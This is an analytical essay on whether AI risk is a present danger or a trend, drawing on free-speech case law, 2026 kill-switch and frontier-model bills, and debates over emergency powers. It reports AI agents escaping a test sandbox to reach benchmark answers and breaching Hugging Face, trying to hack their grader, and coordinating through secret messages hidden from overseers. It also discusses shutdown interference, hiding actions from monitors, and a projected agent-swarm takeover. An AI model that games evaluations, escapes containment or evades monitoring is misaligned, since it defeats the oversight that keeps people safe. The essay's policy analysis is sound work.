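# Are AI Risks a Clear and Present Danger or a Projected Trend?

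## What counts as a clear and present danger, and what counts as a trend

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous now or only becoming dangerous is about both evidence and government power. Some politicians, researchers and company heads think that what AI systems can already do, or have already done, justifies fast and exceptional measures such as halting a release or shutting a system down. Critics reply that the alarm is based mostly on trend lines, which analysts fit to past AI progress and extend to capabilities that do not exist yet. Some people who accept that description still think a good enough projection is a reason to act.

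The same person often describes AI risk as both a present danger and a projection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation. He also expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if scaling laws hold for another year or two. These laws describe the regular relation between the computing power that goes into a model and the model's general cognitive ability. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI is a national emergency, and in the same speech he described the danger as the "possible loss" of many millions of jobs. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency and that the speech changed no law.

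### The phrase in American law

"Clear and present danger" comes from free-speech cases. In 1917, with the United States at war with Germany, the Socialist Party official Charles Schenck mailed leaflets against conscription to drafted men. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that courts must ask whether the words, in the circumstances, created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may lawfully prevent, which he called "a question of proximity and degree." He conceded that in ordinary times the leaflet would have been within Schenck's rights. It did not matter whether any recruit had obeyed the leaflet, because Holmes saw no reason to treat only successful attempts as crimes.

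The word "present" came from criminal law. Shapiro, in *Clear and Present Danger*, traces it to an opinion on attempted crimes that Holmes wrote earlier as a Massachusetts judge. Holmes held that the state could punish attempted arson only once preparations were so advanced that the would-be arsonist had no time left to change his mind. Closeness in time mattered because after that point nothing else was likely to prevent the harm. That reasoning applies to AI better than the facts about leaflets do.

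By the Cold War, the requirement had become a problem for federal prosecutors. They charged the leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that few if any Communist sympathisers were calling for imminent violence. The encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* quotes the appeals judge Learned Hand asking how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait. He answered that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified restricting speech as much as was necessary to avert the danger.

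In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's wording in an opinion for four U.S. Supreme Court justices. He said the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". The defendants had attempted no uprising between 1945 and 1948, but Vinson thought this did not rule out a danger. He pointed to a disciplined organisation, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with the Communist states, none of which showed when an attempt would come.

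Hand's version of the test drops the separate requirement that the harm be close. Closeness matters only insofar as a distant harm is less probable. A small chance of a vast harm can then count as much as a high chance of a modest one, which makes the formula attractive to anyone who wants to act early. Vinson's opinion applies it inconsistently, though. He rejects "success or probability of success" as the criterion, then two paragraphs later adopts a rule that discounts for improbability.

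Eighteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It reversed the Ohio conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible revenge against the government and a march on Congress at a rally filmed by a television crew. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force only when the speaker aims at "producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to bring it about. Hand's formula let the gravity of an evil make up for its remoteness, but *Brandenburg* requires both imminence and likelihood, however grave the evil. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the result, wrote that in the older cases "the threats were often loud but always puny" and that nervous judges had made them look serious.

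The AI debate borrows the phrase "clear and present danger" from First Amendment law. Courts do not apply it as a rule to AI risk, and since 1969 it has not been the governing test even for advocacy of violence. Holmes used it to decide when the government may punish a speaker despite the First Amendment, whereas people who call AI a present danger usually mean that the government should do more. But Hand's formula and the 1969 test disagree about whether a government may act against a harm that is still remote if it is grave enough, and the same question arises for AI.

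### Gravity, clarity and closeness

As applied to AI, "clear and present danger" combines three conditions. Gravity is how bad the harm would be. Clarity is how well the evidence establishes that the danger is real. Closeness is how soon the harm could arrive if nobody intervened. A risk can meet one condition and fail another, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from assuming that a risk that easily meets one condition also meets the others.

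The court cases already show that a danger can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Schenck's leaflets were in the post, so any danger they carried was close, but it was small. In *Dennis*, Vinson called them an "insubstantial gesture". The Communist plot was as grave as a political danger can be, but nobody could say when it would come to anything. In AI, a chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy is a clear and present fault, but far too minor to justify declaring an emergency. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported the opposite case, a September 2026 warning by Anthropic researchers that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. No harm could be graver, but the researchers offered a probability, with no observed case to support it. Biological weapons fall somewhere between. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow"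 the cyber risks he regards as established, which makes them grave, possibly close, and less clear.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Congress has not passed, shows how hard it is to define a clear and present danger in law. The bill sets numerical thresholds for gravity: a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that provides help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. For clarity, the bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It says little about how close the danger must be. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk"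 as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", with no period of days or months, although its emergency powers depend on the risk being imminent.

The same bill uses something like Hand's weighing elsewhere. Licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers keep risk at an acceptable level. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The drafters therefore use this weighing for routine supervision and require imminence only for the power to stop a model.

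### Four kinds of evidence

The systems in dispute are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, and legislators want a fixed threshold. Recent state laws and a federal draft therefore define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Many of the fears concern agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Code and OpenAI Codex as examples of the platforms that connect a model to a computer and let it operate the machine. Evidence about what models do, and not just what they write, has become so important because an agent can act without needing a person to carry out its answers.

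That evidence comes in four kinds.

A capability test shows what a model did under set conditions. Amodei's main example of a demonstrated capability is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which he takes as proof that frontier models can threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Such a test can establish that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether anyone will use it to do so or whether real defenders would stop the attack.

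An incident is an event outside a test in which an AI system, or someone using one, did something harmful or unauthorised. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

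Realised harm is the death, injury or loss itself. Patients dying because an AI-run attack had shut down their hospital's computers would be an example on the scale the House bill addresses. The compromised systems at Hugging Face are a much smaller one. An incident can occur without harm, as when an agent breaks out of its limits but damages nothing. There can also be harm with no incident to report, since AI may cost people their jobs through lawful use.

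An extrapolation extends a pattern in past data. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is an example, since it infers the next two years of the curve from the decade of measurements behind the scaling laws. Predicting what would actually happen from what such a system could do requires a second inference. The October 2025 report from Sanders's office, which Gioino says warned that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million American jobs, depends heavily on this second inference, because employers decide whom to keep and a capability curve does not show what they will choose.

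The line between "present" and "projected" is less sharp than the slogans on either side suggest. A test result shows a present capability, but inferring a disaster from it still requires projection, though less than inferring one from a trend. Inferring a disaster from an incident requires less still. Once harm has occurred, no projection is needed to show that it can, but it is too late to prevent that instance.

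The categories also overlap, and this has legal consequences. The Hugging Face breach began inside an evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported that the models broke out while looking for the answers to a benchmark. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced that same week, cited the breach as a reason for the law. Yet their definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), so, as Tom's Hardware observed, an identical event would not appear to trigger the new emergency authority. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exception. It excludes cases where a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but it has no such exception for loss of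 control, so the breach appears to count as an incident under that bill.

### Emergency action and ordinary regulation

Emergency action is a government's use of fast, exceptional powers outside ordinary lawmaking, for example to halt a release or shut down a system. Ordinary regulation sets standing rules in advance for a whole class of companies. SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) announced in September, is ordinary regulation. It gives companies and the public a way to report possible critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and imposes civil penalties for noncompliance. The national rules OpenAI has called for on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting would also be ordinary regulation.

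The FRONTIER Act addresses both trends and present dangers. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the routine duties of large developers: publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report critical incidents. Breaking those rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the emergency section, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

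The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security comparable authority. Officials could throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown. The bill, from Rep. Ted Lieu and a Republican co-sponsor, would set a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

Whether a measure is an emergency action depends on how it is decided, not on how drastic it is. In an emergency action, an official decides quickly, usually about one system, on the evidence available. Amodei wants a regime like the one for aircraft, in which qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold and the government may block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risks. That is ordinary regulation, because the test and the consequence of failing it are set before the model exists. Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence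 altogether, but it has to pass through Congress like any other bill, and Gioino reported that it had not moved since it went to committee in September.

Governments can also improvise. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The department used export controls, and Axios reported that this forced Anthropic to take both models offline. LawAI, a legal research group, took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that officials had scrambled to use powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company.

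A statute would address part of that complaint, but it would not by itself supply a trigger, meaning a finding, stated in advance, that sets off a particular response. In November 2026 California officials recommended a state power to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a federal power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* fairly describes both as "standards of judgment, not measurements". Holmes's "proximity and degree" had the same weakness, and the courts spent fifty years finding out how broadly it could be applied.

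People who quote Hand's formula for its arithmetic tend to skip another of its terms, the size of the intrusion. He asked whether the discounted evil justified *this much* restriction. A duty to report incidents does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, and it produces evidence that nobody had before. Amodei gives much the same reason for having backed only disclosure laws in 2025, when the form the risks would take was still unclear. Suspending a model that many businesses depend on does a lot of harm if the alarm is false, so it needs a better case. "Is AI a clear and present danger?" therefore has no single answer, but we can debate what kind of evidence, and how strong, would justify a particular action. A decade-long curve might be enough for a reporting law and far too little for a shutdown order, while a break-in by an escaped agent might justify suspending that one model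 but not restricting the rest of the industry.

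## The case that the danger is already here

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought it was too early for binding rules on AI, although he already believed that future models might help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its voluntary safety policy. If the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, trivial ones would probably take up 95% of the compliance effort, and the list would miss some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy.

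Disclosure laws avoided this problem because nobody had to know in advance which risks would matter. Developers would publish their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. The approach assumed that legislators would have good evidence before serious harm occurred.

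By June 2026 Amodei thought there was now evidence of the danger, and he wrote in an essay that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, but he cited no attack in which anyone had used it. Near the end of the essay he referred to "clear and present evidence of AI's risks", which does not imply that any harm has occurred yet.

### Testing and blocking releases

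Amodei's proposed tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block a model only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, would limit the rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

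He deliberately stopped there. He thought today's models were comparable to cars, aircraft or drugs, which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Later models might be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and might need much stricter control. But he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", because those stricter rules would be as hard to design now as testing rules were in 2024. He was applying the same standard to drastic measures that he had once applied to testing, that lawmakers should know what form the danger takes before they write the rule.

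Others had drawn a similar conclusion from Mythos a month earlier. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that no federal agency had authority to review a model before release and that no statute defined "too dangerous to release". He favoured a Senate bill that would make the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. As a narrower option, he suggested requiring companies to notify the government before releasing a frontier model and to give vetted defenders access to it.

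### Calls for stronger powers

The events of July 2026 gave this side evidence beyond test results. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, calls on Congress to act on the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face and three similar cases at Anthropic. The OpenAI models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Anthropic's Claude models were already online because an outside vendor had mistakenly left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to three companies. The article calls these incidents "warning shots" and points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would be committing a felony. It supports the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a third bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

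The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require large developers to keep a working means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order its use after determining that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. Unintended conduct by a model counts as a covered incident if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Even without damage, an incident is covered if a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides an action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

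Casar and Sanders want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do it. Developers would immediately have to stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) calls the "corporate death penalty".

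On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the plan in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing recent escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged. It said that over 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated through secret messages for nearly two weeks before the company discovered the breach. It also noted that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

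Casar said "This is an emergency" the following week, although there had been no new escape or attack. Common Dreams reports that he was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Casar asked Congress to hold hearings and pass the ban.

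Some allies thought the ban went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the kill-switch bill in July. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him in September asking for "a more measured approach", though he credited the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously.

By late November, there was more evidence that the danger was already here. Kornbluh (2026) wrote in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that "the AI emergency is upon us." Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had posed as attackers. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for setting off a bomb and sabotaging the power grid, each time in less than half a day. In simulated combat run by the evaluator Vals, leading models had picked civilians, ambulances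 and a real Iranian school as targets. A security firm said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours.

Kornbluh wants a law that puts duties directly on companies and makes them prove to independent testers that a model is safe, as drugmakers must. Technical and security experts would set the standards by a deadline, and a specialised agency would enforce them. If the agency missed its own deadlines, default rules would take effect. The law would also make developers liable for harm and let citizens and state attorneys general sue. Most of this is ordinary regulation, designed to work faster than Congress and the agencies usually do.

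### The argument in steps

These authors disagree about remedies, but they share an argument that needs no forecast:

1. Frontier models can already find and exploit weaknesses in software on which banks, utilities and governments depend.
2. Their developers cannot reliably keep them within set limits, or notice promptly when they leave them.
3. Federal law does not require developers to fix either problem before release, and gives no official a power designed for stopping a dangerous model.
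4. A government should not wait for deaths before it regulates a product that could kill many people and that its maker cannot fully control.
5. It should therefore impose binding safety rules now, and create a power to stop a model in an emergency.

The first three premises describe the present, so they would remain true if AI progress stopped tomorrow. A good test of whether a demand relies on present evidence is whether it would still make sense after such a freeze. A duty to keep a working off switch would, since the models that escaped would still exist, but a ban on superintelligence would have nothing to prohibit.

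Officials found a way to act against Anthropic's models in June, which seems to weaken the third premise. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, cites the episode in support of his bill. Like LawAI, he objects that officials had to improvise: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He adds that the export rule offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is a good argument for creating the power in advance, even for someone who doubts that anyone should use it soon.

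The fourth premise is a judgement about policy. The comparison with aircraft and drugs only partly supports it, because regulators in those industries can learn from long records of crashes and poisonings which faults kill people and how often. AI has no comparable record, so a regulator would have much less evidence for deciding which test results are unacceptable.

### Danger without much damage

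The argument is easiest to challenge where it treats a capability or a near miss as a present danger. None of these writers points to a death that a frontier model caused, or to damage close to the $100 million in Lieu's bill. Kornbluh opens with outages at banks and the National Security Agency, but does not say that AI caused them. Hacking tests cannot show whether anyone would attack a real bank or get past its defences. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue.

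One reply is that damage has been low partly because companies took precautions that the law did not require. As Parikh noted in The Washington Times, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to just over 50 vetted organisations that run critical infrastructure. Because so few people could use the model, the lack of attacks with it is weak evidence of what would have happened after a general release. The episode also shows a company behaving responsibly without a law, but that is reassuring only if the next company to build such a model does the same. Anthropic's head of safety testing expected competitors to reach the same level within six to 18 months. This is still a forecast, but a modest one, because it concerns only who will have a capability that already exists.

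Lieu instead replies that the OpenAI model meant no harm and "was just trying to finish its homework", which "should scare you more, not less". He is right that, as far as containment goes, the harmless goal was luck. The sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold the model, would also have failed if the model had pursued a harmful goal. His next argument is weaker. He asks what happens when someone gives a model bad intent, but a model that attacks a hospital because a criminal told it to has not escaped anyone's control. Evidence for that danger has to come from cases of misuse, so the Hugging Face breach doesn't support his point.

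The known incidents may also be a small part of the total. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compares them to the first cockroach in an apartment, which usually means an infestation. This inference is about what has already happened, so it does not depend on any trend. It has some support, since Anthropic found its three cases only when it rechecked its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. But more escapes of the same kind would mostly show that containment is poor, not that the next escape is likely to kill anyone. A long run of harmless escapes might even suggest that a deadly one is unlikely.

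It helps to ask Holmes's question about attempted arson, which was whether anything else was likely to prevent the fire. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI's own monitoring would not have prevented a worse outcome, because the company took nearly two weeks to notice. In that respect the danger was close. But unlike Holmes's arsonist, who wanted to burn down a building, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

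The incidents are good evidence that safeguards fail, but they are little help in judging how much harm a failure could do. Capability tests help with that by showing what an escaped model could do if it pursued a worse goal. The Hugging Face breach is so important to this side because it provided both kinds of evidence, as a model discovered a new vulnerability and used it without permission. Together, the incidents and tests make a strong case for cheap, reversible measures such as incident reporting, a working off switch and compulsory cyber tests. The case they make for halting all advanced development is much weaker, because a halt would be enormously costly and would include systems that have not failed in this way.

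### Where forecasts enter

Most of these writers want more than that, or want it faster, and they usually rely on predictions to argue for it. Amodei would let the government block a model on four grounds, but in June he treated only the cyber risks as established. He thought biological risks might come next, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He includes automated research because of how it could affect the other three. The July escapes have since provided some evidence for the risk from AI acting on its own.

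Single sentences can also mix present facts with predictions. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office moves from the fact that AI has helped create new viruses to the claim that it "could" help develop bioweapons that "might" kill tens of millions of people. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the danger is "no longer theoretical", then quotes a supporter who says frontier systems will "soon" give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. Kornbluh puts the government's audit findings about chatbots beside a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. The audit describes what four products did, while Christiano was judging the risk of something that has not happened.

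Readers can easily miss the shift from established facts to uncertain forecasts of much greater harm. If a speech describes a break-in at a software company and then warns of human extinction, a listener may come away believing that catastrophe is certain, although only the break-in, which did modest harm, is certain.

The Casar-Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and also, Roll Call reports, systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If deception or help with weapons is dangerous enough to ban in its own right, the sponsors can defend the ban without mentioning superintelligence, but they have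 to justify withdrawing products that people use every day. The ban depends on a prediction if those traits matter mainly because they could lead to superintelligence.

Lieu's bill stays closest to present evidence because it lets the government act against a model only after something has already gone wrong. In his op-ed, Lieu describes a broader power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which would allow an order based on a forecast.

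## The case for acting on the trend before harm arrives

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he thinks current risks are low, and his estimate is about what could happen later without proper safeguards.

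People who want governments to act now can agree with sceptics that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage, and that the gravest fears are about systems nobody has built. But they expect the worst harms to come too quickly, or be too hard to reverse, for governments to wait until they see them.

### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks and about which safeguards work comes in slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave the public exposed to a danger it could have reduced.

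The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics and policy experts wrote for the state's governor in June 2025, leans towards acting early. The group wanted policymakers to count modelling, simulation and experience with other technologies as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage.

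The atomic bomb is an imperfect precedent, because physicists could estimate its power from a theory of chain reactions before anyone had tested one, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. But most of the group's recommendations don't require such a theory. The group wanted companies to disclose more, outsiders to test models, employees who report problems to be protected, and the state to collect incident reports. A government can do all this before it knows which danger is real, and doing so will give it better evidence.

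Anyone who wants stronger measures has to show that waiting is the worse of the two mistakes.

### Slow laws and permanent harms

In his June essay, Amodei compared politicians trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whose kind need a full day just to greet each other. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Amodei pointed out that models went in only four years from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies.

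Laws often take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the act came into force only in August 2024. Suppose a law takes two years and a dangerous capability is 18 months away. Legislators who start now will be six months late, and those who wait for the capability to appear will be two years late. If the real numbers are similar, a legislature can be on time only by relying on some projection.

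Governments can move faster after a shock. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without any new law. So slowness alone doesn't prove that a government must act before the harm, but it does suggest that a government that waits will have to improvise, with little time to think.

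Speed would matter less if people could always learn from the first disaster. Aviation became safe partly because investigators worked out why aircraft crashed and manufacturers fixed the faults. This works when an accident leaves almost everyone alive to apply the lesson. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) expects that if companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, humanity will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die."

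Lesser harms can be permanent too. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering that it helps people make weapons.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used past disasters to argue for acting on early signs. Before the September 11 attacks, US intelligence agencies had a stream of reports of an imminent plot. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and several analyses had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant. In each case, people with the power to act discounted the warning because acting seemed costly or alarmist.

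These examples are weaker evidence than they look because they include only warnings that were followed by disaster. Without the warnings that came to nothing, we can't tell how often such warnings are right. But most warnings don't have to be right for the op-ed's proposal to make sense. It calls for a weekly council where AI companies and security officials would review incidents and new capabilities, then send an assessment to one senior White House official with the authority to order more testing. The council would need no new agency or law. If most of the warnings it considered were false alarms, the government would lose little besides officials' time.

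### Losing the means to restrain AI

A government might also wait for evidence and get it too late to do much about the danger. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how that could happen.

Barnett asks what would break a possible system of restraint. Under this system, states would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and let other states check that they were complying.

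The system targets training because training is easy to find. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody has found a way to prove to a rival state that no copy is left. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

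He lists 15 ways governments could lose control and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, releasing a model that can survive without human help, steadily improving training methods, and inventing new ones. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. At those rates, a developer two years from now could match today's best model with between a ninth and 1/3,600 of the computing power. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss the new model at either extreme, unless legislators kept lowering it.

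Other losses are political. People may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, and AI companies may gain enough influence to block restrictions. Barnett thinks the companies' influence is reversible, but that public dependence would be hard to undo.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell that a model is good enough at AI research to start producing dangerous successors. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that this point is near.

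His recommendations are easier to defend than his sense of urgency. He wants governments to locate existing AI chips, require tracking devices in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also wants them to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model today. He calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and chipmakers that lost customers would probably disagree.

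### From the pause letter to September 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the best-known early demand to act on the trend. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. GPT-4 could not do most of what the signatories feared, so their case depended on what its successors might do.

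By September 2026, people inside the leading companies were giving similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Christiano published his statement the next day, and three days after that Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

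Researchers at these companies can see unreleased models and internal results, so their alarm deserves more attention than an outsider's. But they are still reporting what they believe, and people who work closely together tend to share assumptions, so their reasons matter more than how many of them are alarmed.

### How Amodei gets from an incident to a forecast

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Together they led him to worry that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His argument combines observations with projections:

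| Step in the argument | Observed or projected? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading their work. | Observed |
| Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. | Observed |
| AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. | Partly observed. Companies can measure their own progress, but the cause is harder to establish. |
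| Progress continues at this rate or accelerates, so a later swarm is far more capable. | Projected |
| The later swarm is about as badly aligned as the first. | Assumed |
| Within 6–12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet. | Projected |

The case depends heavily on its assumption about alignment. OpenAI now knows what went wrong, and its competitors have had a warning, so the next swarm might behave better or have a harder time getting out. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and an agent trained this way may learn to pursue the reward by means its developers never wanted. Fixing one incident would not change that training method. Amodei is hopeful that researchers can make models much safer, but he fears that capabilities will improve faster than alignment does.

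Amodei gave no probability for the takeover, writing only that a swarm "could" be capable of it. His 6–12 months end between March and September 2027, which is soon enough to check. But the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong, because a swarm might have the ability and never use it, or never escape. Testing new models on simulated networks would be a fairer check.

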